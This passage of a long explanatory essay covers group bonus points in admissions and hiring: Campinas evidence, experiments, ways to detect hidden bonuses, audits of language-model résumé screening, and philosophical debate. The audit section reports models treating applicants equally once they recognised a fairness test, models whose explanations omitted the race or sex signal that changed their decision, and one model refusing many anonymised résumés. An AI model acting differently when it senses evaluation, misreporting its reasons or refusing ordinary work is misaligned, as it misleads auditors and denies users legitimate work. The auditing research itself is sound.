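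Estevan and colleagues used a model by Aaron Bodoh-Creed and Brent Hickman to simulate a bonus of about 0.3 SD for a quarter of applicants. Recipients prepared more on average, which raised their expected scores by about a fifth of the bonus. Other applicants prepared less, which lowered their expected scores by about a third of the bonus. These changes shrank by about two thirds when the researchers assumed that extra effort gets harder more quickly, as it might for people already studying hard.

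A reserve and a bonus that produce the same difference in cut-offs give each applicant the same reason to study if everyone wants the same program and the pool is large. They differ when places vary in value, as when applicants compete for colleges of differing prestige. Hickman compared points with quotas in this setting and found that points can let strong members of the favored group study less, while a reserve keeps them competing with one another.

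Suppose group B makes up 30% of applicants and a large bonus puts its best members ahead of everyone in A. A top B applicant who slips behind one B rival then drops one place in the queue for colleges. If every college instead reserves 30% of its seats for B, the same slip moves the applicant down about three places in the overall queue, because only three in ten seats at each level go to B.

Evidence on real reserves is mixed. Estevan and colleagues cite a study in which Black pupils' exam results fell substantially in Rio de Janeiro after its universities introduced large quotas. The study covered all high-school pupils, most of whom might never have applied to a selective university. Another study found that after the University of Brasília introduced its reserve, mixed-race applicants became slightly more likely to retake the entrance exam or enroll in a preparatory course.

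### Preparation for the Campinas exam

Estevan and colleagues couldn't observe how much applicants studied, so they compared each applicant's score on the second round of the Campinas exam with the score predicted by their national exam result and background. If the bonus made public-school applicants study less, their scores should have fallen relative to private-school applicants' between 2004 and 2005.

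The timing made this comparison possible. The university published the rule on August 27, 2004, two days before the national exam, so hardly anyone could have prepared for that exam differently. Applicants had about three months before the first round of the Campinas exam and four and a half before the second. The main comparison includes only applicants who had passed the first round, because those groups were very similar in the two years.

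The gap between public-school and private-school applicants barely changed. This comparison would miss an equal change in effort by both groups, so the researchers also compared real applicants with pupils who take the exam each year only for practice and had no reason to respond to the bonus. The real applicants' scores didn't change significantly relative to the practice group's.

The model predicts different responses at different levels of ability, but the researchers found little sign of them either. Public-school applicants in the lowest quarter of national exam scores improved relative to private-school applicants in the same quarter, but the model predicted the largest improvement in the next quarter up. Public-school applicants also improved in mathematics and chemistry. With ten subjects and several groups to compare, chance alone could produce a few such results.

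Estevan and colleagues suggest that the exam was already so competitive that applicants could hardly study more and had little wish to cut back. They expect a bonus to affect study effort more where competition is weaker. Their study covers only the last few months of preparation, so it can't show whether a permanent bonus changes how hard pupils work through years of school.

### Changes in where people apply

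The Campinas bonus changed which programs applicants listed first. The university filled each program with people who had listed it as their first choice before considering anyone else, so an applicant who listed medicine first and narrowly missed could lose a place in nursing despite scoring far above its cut-off. The bonus made it less risky to list a competitive program first, and applicants could work out by how much because the university published the previous year's cut-offs.

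Estevan, Gall and Morin (2025), in *On the road to social mobility?*, studied about 220,000 applicants from 2001 to 2008. They excluded 2005, when most applicants learned about the bonus only as they registered. The share of private-school applicants who chose one of the five most competitive programs (medicine and four engineering programs) fell from 39.6% to 36.5%, while the public-school share fell from 24.3% to 22.6%. After adjusting for exam scores, background and high school, they found that the bonus raised public-school applicants' chance of choosing these programs by 2.5 percentage points relative to private-school applicants.

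In 2004, only 0.9% of public-school applicants applied to one of the five programs and got in. The bonus raised this figure by about 1.1 percentage points, partly by adding to applicants' scores and partly by leading them to choose more selective programs. This change in choices came mostly from strong applicants. Those at about the 80th percentile of public-school applicants' national exam scores chose programs with cut-offs about 10 points higher than before, while those in the bottom half barely changed their choices.

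Applicants with a university-educated parent gained about twice as much as other public-school applicants in admission to the top programs. Nearly everyone eligible (94%) claimed the bonus, so failure to claim it doesn't explain the difference. Poorer applicants may have known less about how the system works or had less support in applying to top programs.

The University of Campinas wanted half its intake to come from public schools. In 2016 it raised the second-round bonus to 90 points, or 120 for Black, brown and Indigenous applicants, and added up to 80 points in the first round. Marques reports that the university had simulated how large the bonus needed to be, and that public-school applicants won 51.9% of the places.

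The public-school share varied widely between programs. Public-school applicants won 88.2% of the places in medicine, where tenths of a point often separate admitted applicants from rejected ones. Some of them also won places elsewhere and didn't enroll, so public-school students made up 65.5% of those who started the degree. They were 81.8% of new students in computer science and 24.4% in business administration. Parents of rejected private-school applicants complained, and some asked for a quota instead, because it would cap the public-school share at half.

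The medical students who had received the bonus were also less disadvantaged than one might expect. Of these students, 61.5% came from technical schools, which are high-quality public schools that middle-class families also use. A selector who records only whether an applicant attended a public school can't detect this.

### Experiments with extra points

Laboratory experiments can vary the bonus while everything else stays the same. In *Affirmative Action Policies Promote Women and Do Not Harm Efficiency in the Laboratory* (2012), Balafoutas and Sutter paid participants to add numbers and let them choose whether to compete for prizes that went to two winners. The study had 360 participants, according to Rice (2012) in *Gender Equality*. Women tend to avoid such contests more than men do, even when they would do well.

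In their working paper *Gender, Competition and the Efficiency of Policy Interventions* (2010), Balafoutas and Sutter compared a contest with no intervention to four alternatives. Two added one or two points to every woman's score, a third set a quota requiring at least one of the two winners to be a woman, and the fourth repeated the contest if no woman won. They report that both the quota and the extra points led significantly more women to compete, and that the winners were no less able.

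Rice explains how a bonus can avoid lowering the winners' quality. If strong women stay out of an open contest, a weaker man may win. When the bonus draws those women in, they can win on their scores alone. In that case, the bonus works mainly by changing who enters, and few of the winners need the points.

The researchers also tested how people treated the winners, which bears on the objection that a bonus stigmatizes those it helps. After the contest, participants played a game that paid them for coordinating with one another, knowing which intervention had been used and who had won. According to *Scientists show positive effects of affirmative action* (2012), participants could easily have punished winners who had benefited from the intervention but didn't, which Sutter called a surprise.

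This is strong evidence that a small bonus can overcome reluctance to compete, but weaker evidence about a bonus that closes a gap in scores. Men and women usually do about equally well at this kind of addition, and the participants had minutes rather than years to respond.

In *The incentive effects of affirmative action in a real-effort tournament* (Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel, 2013), children from two similar schools competed in pairs at solving sudoku puzzles. Only one school had trained its pupils to solve them. Some of the untrained children received bonuses that raised their totals. The bonuses divided the winners more evenly between the schools without significantly lowering either group's performance, and most children solved more puzzles. The winners' average performance fell only slightly.

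The handicap probably helped because neither side has much reason to try when one is almost sure to win. Cotton, Hickman and Price (2014) found a similar effect in a field experiment that paid pupils by their rank on a mathematics exam and tracked how much they practiced on a website. Affirmative action raised practice and exam results for most disadvantaged pupils. In both experiments the disadvantaged children were far enough behind to be discouraged, whereas the Campinas applicants who reached the second round were already close competitors.

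### Whether the score gap closes over time

Models of repeated selection show when a bonus could increase the future need for one, though a selector may hope it will eventually become unnecessary. These models usually describe lending, where repaying raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it.

Suppose that success raises a person's score by 10 points and failure lowers it by 20. People with a 75% chance of success gain 2.5 points on average if they are selected, while people with a 50% chance lose 5. If a group's parity bonus is large enough to select many people with a 50% chance, it widens the gap it was meant to offset. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work proving that repeatedly equalizing selection rates could leave the disadvantaged group no better off or even worse off.

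Jabbari and Wang instead aim to keep the difference between the groups' average scores below a chosen limit. They measure the price of fairness, meaning the share of the selector's profit lost to this limit. Over a single round, this share can approach 100%, even when the two groups' scores are almost identical.

Over many rounds, the selector can lose little overall if it selects people whose scores are likely to rise. In the example, suppose the selector gains 1 from each success and loses 4 from each failure, so it profits on average only from people with more than an 80% chance of success. It loses an average of 0.25 on each person with a 75% chance, but those people's scores tend to rise. Once their chance of success passes 80%, the selector profits from them on average in every later round. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple policies of this kind can close the gap with little loss to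 the selector, and they support the result with simulations on credit-score data.

This model has no fixed number of places, so selecting one person doesn't displace another. In ranked selection, a bonus can take a place from someone in A who would have succeeded, and the average scores may then converge partly because A gains less. Admissions also differ from the model because each year's applicants are mostly new people, so a successful student can raise the next year's scores only through families, schools or what younger pupils believe they can achieve.

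At Campinas, officials expected the public-school share of places to pass 50% within a few years, as more pupils finished high school. Marques reports that the share jumped from 29% to 34% in the first year of the bonus and then stayed at around 35% for a decade. The bonus grew instead of fading away, as the university doubled the original 30 points in 2013 and tripled them in 2016.

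## Detecting a group bonus from outside

Rejected applicants and journalists usually don't know the scoring formula, so they can't redo the ranking without the bonus, as a selector can. But if they can see the applicants' qualifications and the final ranking, they may be able to work out whether some people received extra points.

A group bonus is easy to detect from outside when there is only one score. In the ten-candidate example, the 6-point bonus puts the candidate with 83 above those with 88 and 85, and the one with 78 above the one with 81. An outsider who knows who belongs to group B can infer from the scores and the full order that the bonus is between 5 and 7 points. With only the list of five winners instead of the full order, the outsider can infer only that it is between 3 and 12 points.

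### Recovering the weights and the bonus together

Most selectors combine several qualifications using weights that outsiders don't know. An applicant who seems to rank too high may just be strong in something that counts for a lot. Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, look for the weights and the bonuses at the same time. They assume that each applicant's total is

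total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + the bonus for the applicant's group

where each x is a qualification and each w is its weight. The largest group gets no bonus, and everyone in any other group gets the same number of points. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It searches for weights, memberships and bonuses that reproduce the whole ranking exactly. The auditor has to limit the number of groups and recipients, because any ranking would fit if every applicant could have a personal bonus.

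In the paper's example, a university doubles the test score, adds the SAT score, and gives under-privileged applicants 5 extra points. The auditor sees only the first three columns of the table.

| Rank | Test | SAT | Under-privileged | 2 × test + SAT | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.8 | No | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 8.6 | No | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 2.0 | No | 21.6 | 21.6 |
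| 4 | 6.0 | 3.2 | Yes | 15.2 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7.1 | Yes | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 8.0 | No | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 4.2 | No | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Yes | 12.5 | 17.5 |

The fourth applicant ranks above the seventh, and the fifth above the sixth, even though the lower-ranked applicant in each pair did better on both exams. No positive weights on the two exam scores can produce that order, so something else must have affected it.

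However, you can't work out the exact formula from the ranking. If the test has a weight of 2 and the SAT a weight of 1, any bonus between 3.7 and 5.5 points gives the same order. Any test weight between about 1.7 and 2.1 times the SAT weight also gives this order with a suitable bonus. In a larger pool these ranges would shrink, because more applicants would have nearly equal totals.

Even then, the ranking wouldn't show whether the last applicant received the bonus, since that person comes last either way. It also wouldn't show whether the university raised the fourth and fifth applicants or took 5 points off the sixth and seventh.

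### Why the search is hard

There are 40,320 ways to rank eight applicants, but a weighted sum of two scores can produce at most 29 of them, because each of the 28 pairs of applicants changes order at most once as the weights change. The first algorithm that Yan and colleagues propose compares each of these possible rankings with the real one. It finds the largest set of applicants who are in the same relative order in both, and treats the others' scores as adjusted. With weights of 2 and 1, six of the eight are in the same order, so two bonuses are enough to explain the real ranking.

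To find group bonuses, a second algorithm treats membership as an extra qualification, with a value of 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The weight on this qualification is the bonus. Because the algorithm has no data on who the members are, it enters each applicant once without a bonus and once as a member of each possible group.

For n applicants and d qualifications, the number of possible rankings can reach roughly n to the power 2(d − 1). With 1,000 applicants, that is about a million rankings for two qualifications and 10²⁴ for five. Each additional group increases the number similarly, because it adds another unknown weight. The search is feasible in principle for a few qualifications and groups, but Yan and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. Even for two qualifications, their first algorithm could handle only 5,000 applicants in half an hour.

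For larger pools, they write the search as a mixed-integer program, as other researchers did to find fair weights. The weights and bonuses are real numbers, each applicant's group membership is a yes-or-no variable, and each applicant's total must be higher than the next-ranked applicant's. A faster version limits the size of the bonus and assumes that a better qualification never lowers the total. It can then immediately mark someone as a recipient if they rank above a person who beats them on every qualification, as with the fourth and fifth applicants in the example. On simulated data, this shortcut found about 95% of recipients with two qualifications but only about 5% with five.

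The largest test used the mathematics, physics and chemistry scores of applicants who took India's engineering entrance exam in 2009. The researchers weighted the subjects equally, added 4 points to every woman's score, and gave the solver only the scores and the resulting ranking. Within half an hour, it found a formula that explained the order of 300,000 applicants. With a second bonus of 6 points for disadvantaged categories, it could handle up to 275,000. In the runs that finished, the solver recovered the exact bonuses and who received them.

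### What a fit can prove

The researchers built the test rankings from a weighted sum plus fixed group points, so these tests show that the method works when a ranking is made that way. An auditor doesn't know whether a real ranking was.

An auditor can mistake an unseen qualification for a group bonus. In the example, the fourth and fifth applicants might have earned their extra points in an interview. The auditor therefore needs to check whether the apparent recipients share a trait, and whether the same bonus fits the other people with that trait.

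A non-linear formula can also look like a bonus. Suppose a school multiplies two scores instead of adding them. Applicant A, with 5 and 5, gets 25 and ranks above B, with 9 and 2, who gets 18, and C, with 2 and 8, who gets 16. No weighted sum with positive weights puts A first, because A beats B only if the second score has more weight and beats C only if the first score does. But adding the scores with equal weights and giving A a bonus of more than 1 point produces the same ranking, although the school gave no bonus.

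A failed search is ambiguous too. Yan and colleagues suggest that if no set of fixed group bonuses explains a ranking, the selector may have treated members of the same group differently. But a non-linear formula or a single manual change could also make an exact search fail. The group method doesn't cover percentage bonuses, such as the University of Cape Town's.

### Testing AI systems with paired résumés

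An auditor who can submit applications to a ranking system can test it more directly by changing only the group signal on a résumé and seeing whether the result changes. Researchers first used this method on human employers. In a US experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points (cited in Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name*). Many researchers now apply the method to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which employers can use to score résumés.

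*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, describes an audit for ranked selection. The researchers write résumés with no identity signals, then make copies that each add one, such as sex, age or disability. They rank every copy against a job description and record how far its score and rank move and whether it stays on the shortlist. They include unqualified candidates too, so the audit can also detect a signal that wrongly promotes someone. In their example, every signal passed the score and shortlist tests, but some results for rank changes were borderline.

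Barach applies the same idea to real decisions. His method replaces an applicant's group signals with those of the advantaged group, scores the applicant again and reports the difference in points. In tests on public income and reoffending records, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked most suspicious found 55% of the people the signals had harmed. The tests didn't include job applications, and the method can't detect signals that nobody has listed.

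Small audits can miss gaps of the usual size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the clearest preference for White names, gave the two applicants different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, and the resulting gap was 2.1 percentage points. With 100 pairs, the standard error would have been about 2.4 points, larger than the gap. Detecting the gap reliably would take about 1,000 pairs.

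The design of the audit can also affect its result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models to rank groups of four applications. When the applications differed only in hobby, neighborhood, or a name signaling race, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias.

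The researchers therefore also varied the applicants' qualifications to make the comparison of names less obvious. They found no significant racial or sex gap in hiring, lending or medical triage after correcting for the number of comparisons. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any group effect. To check that the method could detect a gap, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but was unreliable for gaps of 0.10 or less.

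### The direction and size of the gaps

Recent studies of models' hiring choices mostly find small gaps in favor of women, but the results for race are less consistent. The table shows some of the gaps in callback rates that Gao and colleagues found.

| Model | Gap between Black and White names | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 points in favor of White names | 1.9 points in favor of men |
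| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.8 points in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point in favor of Black names | 2.1 points in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

No model released since 2024 significantly favored White names, and the largest gap in favor of Black names was 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to correct bias reversed its direction and have since moved models toward neutrality. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

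Which group a model favors also depends on the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, but it favored women when Jiafu An and colleagues asked it to score résumés from 0 to 100. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the model gave Black women 0.38 points more than White men with the same qualifications, and Black men 0.30 points less. With a cut-off of 80, this raised Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lowered Black men's by 1.4. An audit that compared only Black and White applicants would have found almost no gap, because the two effects nearly cancel.

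Models can also favor women in hiring but recommend lower salaries for them. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models from 2023 and 2024 were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, yet most of them recommended paying her less. Keita and colleagues found that five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for male versions of the same résumé. Part of that gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a smaller test with the same adjectives in both versions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in only some models.

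The pattern also appears with résumés in a standard Japanese format. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 such résumés. Female names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points on a 10-point scale, although one model showed no significant gap.

Other studies find that models disadvantage Black applicants or prefer White names. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports significant discrimination, especially against Black men, by some systems that retrieve the résumés that best match a job description. In an earlier presentation of the research, the systems favored White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, according to HR Dive. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested leaned toward female names,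 but also toward stereotypically White ones.

### How a learned tilt differs from a declared bonus

Unlike with a declared bonus, the selector doesn't know the size of a preference that a model picks up in training, and it isn't the same for everyone in the group. Developers may not have intended it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates, and suspect that training meant to correct bias went too far. Gerszberg and colleagues similarly speculate about an "affirmative-action-like effect". Neither study tested this explanation.

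The tilt is usually small compared with declared bonuses. If a system interviews about half of applicants and scores are normally distributed, a gap of 3 percentage points in interview rates corresponds to a bonus of about 0.08 SD. A gap of 12 points corresponds to about 0.3 SD, as large as the original bonus for public-school applicants at Campinas.

The same model can show a small gap in one setting and a large one in another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first used simple hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found gaps near zero. When they added a real company's name and location and described its culture, one model's gap in favor of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Some models showed gaps when told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps across the study reached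 12 points and always favored Black and female candidates.

The wording of a job advertisement can instead lower a protected group's scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that assertive, achievement-focused language lowered female candidates' scores, and that language about cooperation partly reversed the effect. Bias can also depend on the individual résumé. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé included a name, while another model scored a well-qualified candidate higher when it did.

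An auditor can't expect to recover the tilt as a single constant with Yan and colleagues' method, because the size of the tilt varies with the prompt and the résumé. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the group signal changed one model's decision, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex.

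Employers can reduce a tilt in some ways. In the Japanese study, telling the models to ignore gender made little difference, but removing the name eliminated almost all of the gap. One model then refused to process 42% of the résumés, apparently because the marker that replaced the name triggered its safety filter. A résumé without a name can also contain other clues to race or sex, and Karvonen and Marks found that models favored applicants who listed a historically Black college. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, but an employer can do this only with access to the model's internals.

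US law bars employers from openly adding points to test scores by race or sex, but an employer using one of these models may be doing something similar without knowing it. The tilt is also unrelated to the score gap that a bonus is meant to close, so it can favor women for a job in which women already have the higher selection rate.

A tilt can also make a correctly calculated bonus, such as one based on low income, the wrong size. Suppose an AI model produced the scores in the normal-score example, and the vendor's update raises every group B score by 3 points. The old 8.6-point bonus then creates the same reverse disparity as when the gap in averages halves, even though the applicants and the published rule haven't changed. A selector who uses such a model therefore needs to repeat the audit and recalculate the bonus whenever the model or its instructions change.

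## Weighing the arguments for and against points by group

A bonus can be legal and correctly calculated and still be unfair. Among the ten candidates, the 6-point bonus gives the last available place to the B candidate who scored 78 instead of the A candidate who scored 81. Philosophers have argued since the early 1970s about whether someone like the B candidate has a good enough claim to the place and whether someone like the A candidate has a right to complain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001), the moral arguments have changed little in that time.

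### Scores that understate ability

The simplest defense of a bonus is that a group's scores are too low and the bonus corrects them. Whether they are too low is a factual question that Cleary's test can partly answer. In 1978 the philosopher James Rachels made a moral version of the argument, holding that white applicants often have better credentials only because they haven't faced the obstacles that Black applicants have, so the credentials don't show greater effort or ability.

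George Sher, another philosopher, objected that obstacles vary within a group, so giving everyone the same preference is too crude. Suppose the test understates the ability of half of group B by 12 points and measures the other half correctly. A 6-point bonus corrects the group's average but leaves every member's score off by 6 points. The average error is also 6 points without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't make the scores more accurate by that measure. It only stops all the errors from going against group B.

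Rachels accepted that a preference could be unjust to some white applicants, but argued that having none would be unjust to Black applicants who had been unfairly held back. This argument is strongest when the selector can't observe the obstacles each applicant faced. If the selector knows each applicant's family income and school, points for those circumstances will usually have smaller errors than points for the group.

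### Roemer's account of equal opportunity

Another argument for a bonus applies even when the scores are accurate. A pupil from a bad school may know less mathematics, but didn't choose the school. The economist John Roemer developed this idea in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He separates people's circumstances, which they can't control, from their effort, which they are responsible for. He calls a group of people with the same circumstances a type.

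Hours of study aren't a fair measure of effort across types, because circumstances also affect how much people study. Roemer therefore compares people by their rank within their type. On this account, someone who does better than 90% of their type has tried as hard as someone who does better than 90% of another type. Opportunity is equal when people at the same rank in different types get the same outcome.

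With two groups and a fixed number of places, this account leads to the quantile rule, b = h − g:

1. Treat groups A and B as two types, and take each person's rank within their group as the measure of effort.
2. If A candidates above a certain rank win places, B candidates above the same rank must win them too.
3. Both groups then have the same selection rate, which is parity, and the quantile rule gives the bonus that produces it.

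A fixed bonus usually meets Roemer's standard only at the cut-off, because the gap between the groups differs at other ranks. Within-group norming would meet it at every rank.

Roemer's account depends on which traits count as circumstances, and he leaves that choice to each society. For the 1,000 pupils applying for 100 places, defining types by income gave a bonus of 10 points, while defining them by school gave 5.8. The account also attributes the whole difference between two types' scores to circumstances, even if pupils of one type are less interested in the subject. Roemer doesn't apply it to every kind of selection, and he accepts that hospitals should choose surgeons for their skill because any other rule would harm patients.

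### Whether anyone can know the right number of points

Taylor (2009), in *Rawlsian Affirmative Action*, uses John Rawls's theory to argue against bonus points, which he calls "soft quotas". Rawls thought that people with similar talents and ambitions should have similar chances, whatever their background. Taylor reads this as a standard for the competition and not for its results, so he accepts training, mentoring and scholarships, which remove disadvantages before the competition. A bonus is different, he argues, because the selector has to choose its size, such as 4, 7 or 15 points on a 100-point scale for a woman or a Black applicant. To choose correctly, the selector would have to know who would have won a fair competition that never took place.

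Roemer argues that a fair competition would select the same fraction of each group. Taylor doubts this, since groups can differ for innocent reasons. Jewish Americans, for example, made up about 2% of the US population but 5% of university faculty, despite a long history of discrimination against them.

Taylor also shows how to estimate the risk of making things worse. Suppose a group holds 4% of the jobs in an occupation, and the best guess of its fair share is 12%, with a standard deviation (SD) of 4 percentage points. If the fair share is really below 8%, raising the group's share to 12% moves it further from the fair share. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability of that is 16%, or 31% if the SD is 8 points.

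According to Taylor, it is worse for a state to cause an injustice than to fail to correct one, so the state shouldn't risk causing one if slower measures would work. But with a standard deviation of 4 points, the change has an 84% chance of bringing the group closer to its fair share. Raising the share only to 8% is safer still. It would move the group further from its fair share only if that share is below 6%, which has a probability of about 7%.

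Taylor accepts small, temporary preferences in rare cases, such as for women in firefighting, where their share is clearly far too low and two decades of other measures haven't ended harassment. Rawls himself may have been more permissive. According to Samuel Freeman, Rawls said in lectures that preferential treatment might be a proper temporary remedy for the effects of past discrimination.

### Repairing past wrongs

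In 1973 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring of women and Black candidates as a way to make amends for their past exclusion. Her main argument covers only equally qualified candidates, although she thought it could go further. If candidates are scored in whole numbers, a half-point bonus would be enough to give this preference, because it would only break ties.

Sher, Robert Simon and Alan Goldman replied that preferential hiring compensates the wrong people and puts the burden on the wrong people. The women and minority candidates who gain have good credentials, so discrimination has probably harmed them less than others in their group. The young white men who lose places are the least likely to have caused the harm. A bonus also helps few people. In the normal-score example, it raises group B's selection rate from 1.7% to 10%, so about 8% of B's candidates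 gain a place and 90% are still not selected. It does nothing for people whose schooling was too poor for them to apply.

The philosopher Carl Cohen argues in *Why Race Preference Is Wrong and Bad* that people hurt by discrimination deserve redress for the injury, not for their skin color. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who supported racial preferences, agreed that compensation was a poor reason for them. He wrote in *The New York Review of Books* in 2003 that compensation is owed to individuals, and that preferring Black applicants now can't compensate earlier generations.

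Mary Anne Warren argued that preferences for women are roughly fair over a lifetime. A man who loses a job because of such a preference has probably benefited from sexism at other times, and a woman who gains a job has probably suffered from it. This argument is more convincing when discrimination affects almost every member of a group. Even then, it doesn't determine how large the bonus should be. The quantile rule uses only the score gap and the selection fraction, so a selector who follows it isn't measuring how much discrimination has harmed anyone.

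### Serving the institution's purpose

Dworkin based his own argument on future benefits. He wrote that selective universities should offer places to the applicants who will contribute most to the university's goals, not award them as "merit badges" for past work. If the country needs leaders from every racial group, training them can be one of those goals. He cited a brief by retired military leaders about the Vietnam War, when more than 10% of servicemen but only 3% of officers were Black. The retired leaders said this imbalance contributed to racial conflict that at times left units unable to fight.

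An institution that defends group preferences as a means to a goal needs evidence that they serve it. The medical school of the University of California at Davis reserved 16 of its 100 places for minorities, partly to supply doctors to communities that lacked them. In the 1978 *Bakke* case, Justice Lewis Powell rejected that defense because the school had no evidence that the reserve would do so. He accepted student diversity as a goal, but not the reserve as a way to reach it.

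Universities also defend preferences by claiming that racial diversity has educational benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether universities would abandon preferences if studies found no such benefits. It also points out that if students need a racially mixed campus for a good education, then graduates of historically Black colleges such as Spelman have had a poor one.

The University of Michigan's law school said it wanted enough students from each minority to keep them from feeling isolated. The number needed for that shouldn't depend on how many apply, but *Winks, Nods, Disguises-and Racial Preference* (Cohen, 2003) cites figures from Chief Justice William Rehnquist in which admissions closely tracked applications. Black applicants were 9.7% of the pool and 9.4% of those admitted in 1995, and 7.5% and 7.3% in 2000.

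Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave another reason in *Grutter*, that citizens will have more confidence in their leaders if they can see that people of every race can reach the top. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that an elite drawn from only some parts of a segregated society won't understand the rest. These are reasons to want a substantial number of people from each group, but not necessarily parity. If very few members of a group apply, a bonus that produces parity will still select very few of them.

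### Equal records and unequal treatment

Many opponents object in principle to preferring one person to another with an equal or better record. In 1973 Lisa Newton argued that favoring women and Black people violates equal citizenship just as the earlier discrimination against them did. Cohen holds that a group should never get an advantage because of physical characteristics irrelevant to the award.

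Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea, called individual fairness. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) as treating similar people similarly. For selection, the condition is

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where M(x) is person x's chance of being selected and d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the purpose of the selection. If each score point counts as a difference of 0.05, two people who are 3 points apart may have chances that differ by at most 15 percentage points.

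The 6-point bonus breaks this rule because it guarantees a place to the B candidate with 78 and gives none to the A candidate with 81. Selecting without the bonus also breaks it, because the A candidate is then certain of a place and the B candidate has no chance. Any strict cut-off treats people just above and just below it very differently. To satisfy the rule, the selector would need a lottery in which the chance of winning rises gradually with the score.

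Even with a lottery, the selector has to decide who counts as similar. Suppose each extra point adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning, and the test scores every B candidate 6 points too low. Without a bonus, a B candidate's chance is 30 percentage points lower than that of an equally able A candidate. If the test is accurate, a 6-point bonus creates a gap of the same size in B's favor. Dwork and colleagues recognized that individual fairness and parity conflict when two groups differ greatly on the chosen measure. Their compromise still requires similar treatment of similar people within each group but relaxes that requirement between groups. A fixed bonus works in much the same way because it never changes the order within a group.

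Dworkin answered the objection by distinguishing two rights. A right to equal treatment means everyone gets the same thing, such as one vote. A right to treatment as an equal means officials give everyone's interests the same concern, even when a policy leaves some people worse off. He thought a rejected applicant can complain if the policy comes from prejudice or contempt, but not merely because it used race. Cohen replied that awarding benefits by race repeats the original injustice, because it gives moral weight to skin color.

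The principle of treating equals equally can't settle this dispute. For example, age and disability are relevant to government help only because society has decided to meet certain needs. Goldman took a middle position. He thought rational people would choose a rule of hiring the most competent, but that the rule is fair only if people have had equal opportunities. He therefore allowed limited, temporary exceptions that would make future opportunities more equal.

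### The people who lose places

The A candidate with 81 did nothing wrong and may have worked as hard as anyone. Defenders of bonuses reply that nobody is entitled to a place before the selector has set the rules. In *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, Thomas Nagel argued instead that justice doesn't require preferences, but that they aren't seriously unjust either, because the system they depart from is already unjust. In his view, people don't deserve the large differences in income and status that come with credentials.

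Nagel's answer is less comforting to a displaced candidate who is also poor. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that a racial quota can require higher scores from poor applicants outside the minority group than from minority applicants in rich areas. In their model, this is more likely when the quota is larger or the gap in preparation between rich and poor areas is smaller. A bonus based only on race always has this effect. In the normal-score example, A candidates, rich or poor, need a raw score 8.6 points higher than B candidates.

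The burden also falls on a few people. If 1,000 people apply for 100 places in that example, 25 of the 700 A candidates lose a place and the other 675 are unaffected. A rejected academic made a related complaint in a letter to The New York Review of Books. After 14 years in his field, he learned that a university would interview only Black candidates for a post. He thought it would be fairer to review all jobs, senior and junior, than to treat excluded applicants as "necessary casualties". Few employers would reopen jobs that people already hold, so newcomers usually bear the loss. Losing a rare job is also much worse than losing a university place when a similar university has room.

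### Who gains, and how others see them

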